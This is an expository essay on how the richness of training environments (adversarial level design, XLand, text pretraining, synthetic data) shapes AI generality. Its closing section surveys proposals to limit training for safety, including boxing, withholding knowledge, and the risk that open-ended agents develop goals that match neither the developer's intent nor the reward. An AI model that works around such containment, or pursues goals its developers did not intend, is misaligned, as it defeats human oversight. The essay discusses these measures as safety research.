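The PAIRED designer gets the most reward from the short corridor, the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist mostly can't. An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would get the same reward from the walled-off goal and the long maze. Once the protagonist masters the corridor, the regret there drops to zero and the PAIRED designer has to build something harder. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design (2021)* notes that such a designer could in principle produce an endless sequence of new levels.

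Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which neither side can do better, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. At that equilibrium, the protagonist will solve every solvable maze, provided that one policy could solve them all and that success is always worth clearly more than failure. But training several networks against each other may never reach such an equilibrium.

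In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. The program that designed PAIRED's training environments was given no description of a maze. But the test was still to find a goal among walls, so by Chollet's standard the agents showed little more than local generalization.

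Later methods mostly gave up the trained designer. Prioritised Level Replay generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and goes back to those with the highest estimates. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to high-scoring levels, as POET does. Without an antagonist, these methods need another estimate of regret. A common one is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\bigr),$$

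the gap between the agent's best result so far on the level, $R_{\max}$, and the result it expects from what it sees at each step, $V(o_t)$, averaged over the $T$ steps of an attempt.

A level with high estimated regret can still be redundant if it is nearly identical to one the agent has already trained on. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, compared levels by the situations the current agent gets into and the actions it takes there. Choosing levels only for their difference worked better than choosing them only for estimated regret, and combining the two worked best. This separates the effect of variety from that of difficulty and shows that both contribute.

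The estimates turned out to be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that steers by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the agent solved only sometimes. The estimate given above rose slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that an agent that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its own results well, which makes $V(o_t)$ unreliable. Exact regret worked well where they could calculate it.

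### When most random tasks teach nothing

All methods that pick from randomly generated levels need the generator to produce some good ones, which gets harder as the tasks become more complex. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates a very broad range of two-dimensional physics problems from four parts: circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Walking robots, pinball and a lunar lander all fit this format. But most levels the generator could produce are either trivial or impossible. It can remove levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, but it cannot practically check whether a level has a solution.

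Matthews and colleagues used a method that Rutherford and colleagues had proposed in place of regret. If an agent solves a level in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the level's learnability is

$$p\,(1-p).$$

The first factor is the chance that an attempt supplies an example of success, and the second is the room for improvement. Impossible and mastered levels both score zero. A level that the agent solves one time in ten scores 0.09, and one that it solves half the time scores 0.25, the maximum. With the usual settings, the method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 most learnable. It then trains the agent for a while on an even mix of these and newly generated levels before searching again. The search requires extra simulation, but this takes little time on fast simulators.

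Rutherford and colleagues reported that this method beat the regret-based methods in four kinds of environment, including on the levels where each agent did worst. Matthews and colleagues found that the older methods did no better than random selection in Kinetix.

They then trained agents on random levels for five billion steps and tested them on 74 levels designed by people. Agents trained on small levels solved most of the small test levels at the first attempt. On medium levels they solved some, and on the largest levels progress was very slow and sometimes reversed. Matthews and colleagues suggest that larger random levels are more often impossible, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

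Learnability can't fix this, because it only selects among the levels the generator produces. If one large level in a hundred were learnable, a batch of 5,000 would contain about 50, far fewer than the 1,000 the method calls for. A success rate of zero also doesn't distinguish an impossible level from one the agent could solve after some preparation. The score is calculated for each level separately, so a thousand learnable levels may all train the same skill. The score also works only where chance plays no part in how the simulated world responds. If a coin toss decided a level, the agent would succeed half the time forever, and the level would keep the maximum score while teaching nothing, much like the noisy television.

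Random physics problems were still useful as preparation. Matthews and colleagues found that agents trained on them first usually learned a large test level faster than agents trained only on that level. In one level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent prepared on random levels, without having seen this one, succeeded in about 5% of its first attempts, and after a little more training it succeeded reliably. As with POET's walkers, training on other tasks gave the agent a starting point that training on the target task alone did not. The researchers stress that preparation made this kind of difference in only 2 of the 74 levels, and in at least one level it slowed learning.

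### Opponents as a source of tasks

Competition avoids much of the trouble with generators, since an opponent of about equal strength is neither trivial nor impossible to beat. DeepMind's AlphaGo and the systems that mastered StarCraft and Dota 2 all used this approach.

The best-known example outside board games and commercial video games is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment from 2019. Hiders learned to wall themselves in with movable boxes. Seekers then learned to climb the walls with ramps, and hiders learned to take the ramps out of play before the seekers could reach them. The rules did not change, and OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, but each side's new strategies created new problems for the other. Dennis and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that competition can produce skills the developers did not anticipate.

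Wang and colleagues doubted in 2019 that competition between agents could produce very general abilities. Two agents will not learn to write poetry by competing at Go or pushing each other off a platform, however long they continue, because neither contest requires it. Competition can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can always find a better reply to the opponent's latest habit, and after three changes both players are back where they began. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a system that never stops learning may only rotate through a few strategies without accumulating anything. For competition to produce general abilities, the games themselves probably have to vary as well.

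### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried this on a large scale with XLand, a three-dimensional simulated space described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and the other players' behaviour. Goals consist of simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide-and-seek, one player earns reward whenever it sees the other, and the other earns reward whenever nobody sees it. Other goals join several relations with "and" and "or". For example, an agent might have to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or keep an opponent in view.

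These few ingredients allow more than $10^{16}$ different landscapes of nine by nine tiles. With about 200 possible relations, and goals that offer three options of three relations each, there are more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

Scores in different games are not comparable, so Stooke and colleagues divided each score by the best that any mixture of their trained agents had achieved in that game. They then compared agents on their results from their worst game up to their median game. One agent counted as better than another only if it was at least as good at every point in this range and better somewhere. An agent that excelled at fewer than half the games and scored nothing in the rest would get zero throughout the range, so the measure favours breadth.

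Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of these tasks did not succeed. The researchers instead kept changing the tasks based on the agents' results, trained a population of agents at once, and had each generation start by imitating the previous one. Each component helped, and choosing tasks to suit the agent worked much better than drawing them evenly from the whole space.

The final agent had played about 700,000 games. In tests, it earned some reward in every task that a human could solve, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek that it had never played. When it had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it reached a state that brought reward, then stayed there. Half an hour of further training on a new task could greatly improve its score, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

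The standard for success in these tests was low. An agent earns some reward if its goal is true at any moment of a two-minute game, and Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any particular task. Every game also has the same controls, the same physics, and the same three object colours and four object shapes, so the $10^{37}$ games may differ much less than one would expect from their number. Matthews and colleagues add that all XLand players have the same kind of body, and they doubt that XLand could represent the levels on which they tested Kinetix.

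DeepMind followed XLand in 2023 with AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variants in a new version of the same world. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA learned to solve an ever wider range of unfamiliar tasks, either at once or after a few attempts, and adapted to new ones about as well as people do. Training prioritised the tasks from which the agent had most to learn. Larger agents, and agents trained on more tasks, generalised to a wider range of environments. New abilities became rarer after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of the task space and the size of the network, and they call AdA open-ended only over about a month.

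AdA is probably the best evidence for this view, since variety and size both helped. But it also shows the view's main weakness, because even 25 billion task variants eventually stopped providing new challenges, as did POET's first obstacle courses. A program that generates tasks can only recombine what its designers put into it, and none of these simulated worlds has produced an agent with anything close to a language model's range of abilities.

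### New rules and generated worlds

One response is to vary the rules as well as the tasks. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that much of what developers call scaling up environments only adds tasks under fixed rules. They count an environment as new only if it changes the available actions, their effects, the observations or the feedback. They define a task as a goal within those rules, with constraints, a starting situation and a way to check success. They argue that language-model agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail when the rules change, and that adding more tasks under the same rules won't fix this.

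They measure the difference between two environments $E$ and $E'$ by how well an agent could tell them apart:

$$d(E,E')=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\bigl(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\bigr).$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\Pi$ is the set of agents used as probes. The distance between two environments is zero if every probe produces the same distribution of records in both, however different their code may be. On this account, most of XLand's variety is in its tasks. Kinetix goes a little further, because the body the agent controls, and therefore the effect of each motor, changes from level to level.

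Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to produce new rules in bulk. The first is to write them as programs. EnvScaler, for example, builds environments for agents that use software tools by changing which tools exist and how they respond. AutoEnv generates environments that differ in their rules and in how they measure success. Programs are easy to control, and a developer can check that they work.

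The second way is to train a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so it can replace a simulator. Hughes and colleagues give Genie, a model from Google DeepMind, as an early example. They suggest combining world models with models trained to evaluate success, to produce tasks in far larger and more lifelike spaces than any existing simulator offers. Zhang and colleagues agree that world models could provide a wider range of environments, but warn that special tests are needed to ensure that the generated worlds are valid and controllable. If a world model wrongly predicts what a lever does, the agent will learn the wrong effect. Zhang and colleagues' claim that new rules will produce more general agents than new tasks comes from a position paper and is still supported mainly by argument.

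Language models can also choose the tasks. In Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft, a language model proposes what to attempt next, revises a program until it works, and stores the program for later use, without any change to the model's weights. Other researchers ask a language model which of many possible tasks would be interesting. This addresses a problem that open-endedness research has had from the start. New tasks are easy to generate, but most don't interest people. Hughes and colleagues think language models can help because they have learned from human writing some sense of what people find worthwhile. The researchers therefore treat broad data and open-ended training as complements. Their endless supply of tasks would depend on a model first trained on a fixed body of text.

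## The view that broad data and scale are enough

Many researchers think a network can gain most of its general capabilities from a fixed body of text, if the text is broad enough. On this view, nobody has to design a set of tasks or a program that keeps generating new ones. They argue that a large network with enough computing power becomes generally capable by learning to predict varied human data, because predicting such data well requires general abilities.

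### Text as a training environment

People write about almost everything they do, so a large corpus contains tax advice, repair manuals, arguments about football, computer programs and mathematical proofs. During pretraining, a model goes through this text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \log_2 \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Bigr],$$

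where $x_t$ is the piece that actually comes next, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1/2 costs the model one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs it three.

The formula is the same for every passage, but different passages require different abilities, as Marks and colleagues showed with examples of arithmetic, chess and stories. Each kind of passage is in effect a task, and the corpus determines how often it comes up. Even researchers who doubt that text prediction is sufficient accept that it covers many tasks. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward is enough* that their field used to treat parsing, word meaning, summarising and dialogue as separate problems, and that a single predictive objective brought progress on many of them.

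Breadth also helps to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the input with no change to the network's weights. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, use an earlier result about networks that learn to predict sequences from many different tasks. A fully trained network of this kind behaves approximately like

$$\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\approx\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\tau).$$

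Here $\tau$ is a task and $p(\tau\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the text so far comes from that task. The network infers the task from the text and predicts accordingly. Suppose a quarter of the word lists in a corpus translate English into French and the rest translate English into Spanish. At the start of a new list, Spanish is the better guess. After "cat, chat", the probability of French is close to 1, and the best continuation of "dog" is "chien". Experiments with small regression problems have measured how many tasks a network must train on before it can do this with new tasks.

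GPT-3 made this ability famous in 2020, and models in late 2026 go much further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people and tests which ones models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

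These results do not show that broad data is sufficient, because reinforcement learning also contributed to them. Researchers have to study the stages separately to find out how much each contributes.

### A simple reward in a rich world

Silver and colleagues, then all at DeepMind, proposed a different single objective, which is reward. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward in some environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The researchers also imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying technology or found a pebble-collecting company.

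On this account, one long life in one complicated world supplies enough variety for general intelligence, without a large set of separate tasks. An animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, and it may be injured or live through a drought. Each time, it has to apply what it learned in earlier situations.

The proposal keeps the objective simple and relies on the environment for all the richness. If the pebble collector lived in a bare room with ten pebbles on the floor, the same reward would select for little more than walking and picking things up. Silver and colleagues give a similar example. When AlphaZero was trained only to win at Go, it acquired a wide range of abilities, all of them for playing Go.

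The researchers ask which environment would produce the most intelligent behaviour, but set this aside as a less profound question than which objective would. They expect some form of intelligence to emerge whatever the details, because human brains develop sophisticated abilities in every culture. But every human culture is a rich environment, and evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so we can't infer from human development how much poorer an environment could be and still produce intelligence.

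Ngo's point about local minima applies here too, since an agent that gets a steady reward from picking up pebbles on a beach may never try a longer route to more reward, such as founding a company. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learners will succeed in practice, but they don't guarantee how quickly, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls their claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that they repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint has some force, since one can say after the fact that almost any useful ability serves some reward.

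Text prediction also combines a simple score with a demanding environment. The disagreement is about whether a record of the world can replace a world the agent can act in. Silver and colleagues argue that a fixed data set is enough only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, however many there are, would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They also expect people to need language for events that no corpus covers, such as efforts to control a new disease. Like Hughes and colleagues, they think a system has to act and test its ideas to get beyond what its data contains.

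### When human data runs out

Two of the same researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), later turned this into a forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that the strongest systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, because most of the high-quality sources that could still improve them are used up or soon will be. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data would help only for a while, since an improving system will outgrow it. They conclude that systems must learn mainly from their own experience, which becomes more demanding as they improve.

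Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated about a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking program that provided a reliable reward for each.

They illustrate the danger of relying on human data with a thought experiment. A system trained on the reasoning of people who lived 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by testing predictions against the world. A system that only imitates people has no such check and may inherit their mistakes.

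Silver and Sutton nevertheless attribute generality to broad data. In their history of the field, systems that learned by trial and error in simulators mastered Go, poker and StarCraft but never progressed to messy, open-ended problems. Language models gained a much wider range of abilities because their training data contained examples of so many tasks. They say that in the shift to language models, the field lost systems' ability to discover things for themselves, as AlphaZero did when it found new strategies in chess and Go. Their argument is therefore mainly about how to exceed human performance, and much less about how to build a system that can do many things.

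AlphaProof supports only part of the forecast. It shows that experience can extend an ability far beyond the human examples, but in a field where a program can check every answer. For other fields, Silver and Sutton suggest rewards from measurable consequences, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. A user would state a broad goal, and a neural network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward. They offered this as a sketch and had no experiment to support it. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the idea, with about a billion dollars of initial funding.

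### Data from random programs

If text works as training data because it contains so much human activity, a model trained on data with no human content should learn much less. Some researchers have tested this by training models on data generated from simple rules. Removing chosen topics from a human corpus is a different experiment, because the rest of the human content remains.

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the data as broad as mathematics allows. They started from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. The probability it assigns to a sequence that begins with $x$ is

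$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $p$ is a program whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If the shortest program behind an endless stream of data is $N$ bits long, the method makes fewer than $N$ errors and then predicts the rest perfectly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes such a predictor as a mixture of experts, with one expert for each possible program.

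No computer can carry out the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever. But running random programs is an easy way to generate examples. Grau-Moya and colleagues used a tiny programming language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. They then trained several types of neural network to predict these outputs symbol by symbol, for 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences per step.

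Apart from the limits on length and running time, this training environment includes every pattern that a computer can produce. The networks learned to predict the outputs well, and larger networks did better. The researchers then tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks that were not part of this training, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers showed the most transfer, but the gain in accuracy was small.

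The reason is probably that a task can be in the distribution and still almost never come up. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare or play chess, but the chance of drawing such a program is negligible. If the shortest program that produces a certain pattern is 1,000 bits long, its weight is $2^{-1000}$, and no realistic amount of training will include it. Human text gives much more weight to the things people care about, which Grau-Moya and colleagues name as its advantage over their own data.

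They also proved that, under mild conditions, changing the probabilities of the programs preserves the guarantee that every pattern is covered. Better sampling increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold. A developer could therefore favour programs that resemble useful human tasks. But somebody would have to decide which programs those are, and the choice of probabilities would then reintroduce human knowledge.

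### Data from cellular automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, went to the other extreme and trained each model on a single rule. The rules were those of elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. A rule assigns a new value to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are $2^8=256$ rules, or 88 if symmetric equivalents are counted once.

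Some rules soon make every cell the same, and others settle into a repeating pattern. Chaotic rules produce something close to noise. A few produce complex structures that are neither regular nor random. One such rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row of cells.

For each rule, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model architecture from 2019, to predict how the row would change. They then froze the inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on puzzles with coloured shapes, chess games and Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. If the frozen layers contained something reusable, the model should learn the new task faster or better. The table shows how strongly the results correlated with the complexity of the automaton's data.

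| Test | What the researchers measured | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy shape puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard shape puzzles | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

More complexity helped only up to a point. The measure in the table counts how many different substrings a sequence contains, so random noise also scores high. Models trained on some of the chaotic rules did poorly on the hard puzzles and on chess, presumably because those rules produced too little structure to learn. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the rows, so that each row was still complex but no longer followed from the one before, models took much longer to learn the easy puzzles.

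The models trained on complex data also attended to earlier rows, even though the current row is enough to work out the next one. The researchers suspect that this use of earlier rows is what carries over to other tasks.

The experiment separates complexity from breadth better than any comparison of human data sets could. Each model was trained on only one rule, but some rules prepared models much better than others. A narrow source can therefore teach something reusable if it produces complex enough behaviour. The separation is imperfect, though, because the training data for a rule like 110 came from many random starting rows, which can produce very different behaviour.

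The researchers conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity", but their results don't come close to supporting this. On the shape puzzles, nearly all the models eventually reached almost perfect accuracy, so complexity affected how fast they learned, not whether they could. On the hard puzzles, complexity accounted for about 15% of the variation in speed (a correlation of 0.39). No model could do any new task until it had trained on it.

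Later work has pursued the more modest idea that rule-generated data can prepare a network for other training. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses automata whose update rule is a neural network. It builds on two 2025 studies by Shinnick and colleagues. One reports that transformers trained on rule-generated data contain modular structures for algorithmic reasoning, and the other uses such data as a warm-up for networks that process images. Similarly, Matthews and colleagues found that training on random physics problems sometimes gave an agent a better start on a human-designed level. In both cases, the useful abilities still had to come from later training on something closer to the target.

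### What lies close to a pretrained model

If pretraining on broad data produces general abilities, later training should have little left to build. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by changing the weights of pretrained language models at random. Let $s(\theta)$ be a model's score on some task. They define the solution density as the probability that a small random change $\epsilon$ raises the score by at least $m$:

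$$\delta(m)=P_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\bigr].$$

The two researchers set the size of the random weight changes, $\sigma$, to 0.001. The density is the share of these changes that improve the model. In an untrained network it is close to zero, and one has to search for good weights step by step. The researchers expected a higher density in pretrained models and measured it in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose with model size.

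Most of the improved models were specialists. Gan and Isola tried 500 random changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. A change that helped a lot with one task often made the model worse at others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. They compare the pretrained model to a jack of all trades surrounded by many experts, each better at something.

They then turned guessing into a training method that creates a few thousand random variants of a model, tests each on training examples, keeps the best 50 and decides every answer by a vote among them. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. The comparison favoured guessing, since it combined answers from 50 models while the standard methods often got a single attempt. When the other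 methods also used voting, the differences became small.

Some of the improvement came only from how answers were formatted. When 50 variants of a 3-billion-parameter model voted on the answers to a set of school mathematics problems, they got 86.7% right. Gan and Isola traced 12.3 percentage points of this to problems the original model got wrong. Another 19.0 points came from problems it had solved but answered in a format the marking program did not accept. A large part of the gain from standard reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

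Size alone does not create a thicket. Random guessing failed with untrained networks of any size, and it did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. A smaller experiment suggests that variety in the data matters too. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves and then tested them on a straight line. When the training data included several kinds of curve, such as waves, lines and steps, small random changes to the weights produced many different continuations, and some fitted the line well. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect at continuing them, but small changes to its weights all produced nearly the same continuation. Small changes to an untrained network produced no good solution.

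In Ngo's terms, broad pretraining seems to move a network from a part of the loss landscape where paths to good solutions are hard to find to one where they are short and plentiful. This supports the view that current models' broad abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later training largely selects among abilities already within reach. It may also explain why very different methods of later training often give similar results.

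But the experiments covered fairly small models and tasks with short answers. The gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew, and Gan and Isola leave open whether the method could teach a model a dramatically new skill. Teaching one might require training to search outside the thicket. Reinforcement learning that prepares a model for a week of work, or for an original proof, may well do this. AlphaProof's training, which involved a hundred million proofs, is hard to describe as a small step from its starting point.

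### Tasks without a checkable answer

Current models may also be less general than their best results suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. In their own first experiment, leading AI agents had to do open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

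METR's November update found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

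These findings show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence of change over time, using data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, extrapolations from benchmarks predicted tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Tasks in OpenAI's data also lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But because this evidence compares forecasts with everyday use, it doesn't directly compare verifiable tasks with open-ended ones. Everyday use may also depend on which jobs people choose to give to AI.

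Defenders of broad data and scale can reply that models may be improving at open-ended work even if they still fall short of experts. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat their tests with newer models. For tasks that no program can grade, Silver and Sutton would look for rewards in the world, but a system has few chances to learn from rewards that arrive years after its decisions.

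The gap counts more against the claim that broad data is enough than against the claim that generality starts with broad data. Pretraining text contains plenty of research proposals, philosophical arguments and reviews of both, so models have seen open-ended work as well as checkable work. If the gap comes from what reinforcement learning rewards, then a little later training on other tasks reliably brings out some abilities but not good judgment. Gains in coding and mathematics would then carry over only partly to open-ended work, even in models pretrained on almost everything people have written.

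## The proposal to limit training environments for safety

People have proposed several kinds of limits on what AI systems can learn from, with the aim of keeping them safe. The same discussions often include limits on what a system can access, but those don't necessarily make its training less rich.

| What developers limit | Example | What can stay rich |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks that training rewards | A system that only translates | The text it learns from |
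| Knowledge of chosen subjects | A theorem prover that knows no chemistry | Its ability to learn |
| The tasks a system invents for itself | A maze designer that may raise the difficulty only slowly | The tasks that people set |
| What the system can reach | A model with no internet connection | Everything it learns from |

### Bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could surpass humans at almost everything without any single system having to be general. Developers would build many separate services, such as translating languages or steering cars, and some would help develop others. LessWrong, an online forum, defines such a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler believed that AI development already worked this way and recommended continuing it.

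He expected such systems to stay narrow because unneeded abilities use up resources. One can write this as training that maximises

$$S(\theta,T)-\lambda\,C(\theta),$$

where $S(\theta,T)$ is the score on the single task $T$ of a network with weights $\theta$, $C(\theta)$ is the computing power it uses, and $\lambda$ is how heavily developers count that cost. An ability that doesn't help with $T$ raises $C$ and leaves $S$ unchanged, so strong optimisation removes it. Drexler compares this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers. Developers can also set $\lambda$ higher than the real cost of computing in order to keep a system narrow.

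The argument does not apply to abilities that help with the task. Drexler notes that good translation requires knowledge of people's motives, sports and technical subjects, and he does not want to withhold it. He thinks a translation system can know a lot about the world and still only translate, because it only turns one string of text into another. But a language model does the same, and a single model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions. Predicting text rewards so many abilities that limiting a system to that task barely narrows what it can do.

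*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It proposes that developers build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaGo qualifies because it is narrow. A very capable general system could also qualify if it only answered questions and could not act independently.

Only narrowness would require limiting what a system learns from, and Aguirre's main measures are liability, licensing and caps on computing power. He expects that a specialised system might spend half its computing budget on general pretraining, to support a superhuman skill with near-human general intelligence. He admits that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

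### Withheld knowledge

Developers could instead leave chosen subjects out of training. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting", which means limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or its access to information. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, says that it may be hard to make an AI weak enough to be safe but still useful, and that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

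*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) sets out a detailed four-step plan for withholding knowledge. The plan assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems.

1. An AI system rewrites another as the shortest program that can still learn well. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) The program takes its tests only after a period of teaching, so it needs the ability to learn but hardly any facts. Vocabulary drops out, for example, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later.
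2. Developers teach each copy of this program one specialised subject and control exactly what goes in, which Drexler calls knowledge metering.
3. After each problem, they can restore the specialist from a saved copy so that it doesn't accumulate information from its tasks.
4. They connect several specialists to work on larger problems.

Each specialist starts as a general learner, so the plan does not rely on limited training to make it a weak learner. By Chollet's measure, a specialist could be highly intelligent while having few skills. The plan's safety depends on what the specialist can't work out for itself. Some facts can't be inferred from others. For example, a specialist couldn't work out the vocabulary of Chinese from physics, however much physics it knew. But Drexler concedes that when a system has samples of informal knowledge about the world, it may be "extraordinarily hard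 to judge" what it could infer from them.

Training agents inside a closed simulation would withhold nearly all knowledge of the real world, including the existence of their developers. The simulated world could still be varied and demanding, so the agents might become good learners. However, ordinary text is full of information about the real world, so developers would need another source of language, perhaps years of conversation with people playing characters in the simulation.

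### Tasks that systems invent for themselves

A system that chooses its own tasks may learn things its developers would have left out. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can constrain such a process to produce safe results. They think control is difficult because the developer's influence is indirect, and they compare the developer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. A developer may want helpful general intelligence but reward agents only for surviving and reproducing, and the agents may then develop desires that match neither the developer's goal nor the reward. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans invented birth control.

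They offer few confident recommendations but suggest some experiments. In one, an algorithm would have to find as many new ways for an agent to behave as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This would test whether a search can avoid forbidden behaviors without first trying them.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, suggest two kinds of restraint. Developers could keep a system's new behaviour within a small distance of behaviour they know to be safe, or they could set a complexity budget that limits how much each new product differs from the last. The researchers define the risk of a future product $A_{t'}$ as

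$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the harm it does and $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by time $t$. The product counts as safe if $R_t$ stays below a chosen threshold. A later product may exceed the threshold even if every earlier one stayed below it, so developers have to keep repeating the test.

A budget of this kind limits how fast a system changes, but not how much it can change in total. If each maze may be 5% harder than the last, the difficulty can still grow more than elevenfold in 50 rounds. Sheth and colleagues would allow open-ended research more freedom in art and games than in science or robotics, where failures could be severe.

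### Richness and reach

A developer can train a model on a saved copy of the web and give it no live connection to the internet. The saved text is as varied as the original, but the model can't send email or alter a website. Bostrom calls this kind of restriction boxing. It makes the training environment less rich only if the model would have learned from responses it received over the connection. Conversely, a bot that bids in auctions may have learned from a very poor environment and still spend real money.

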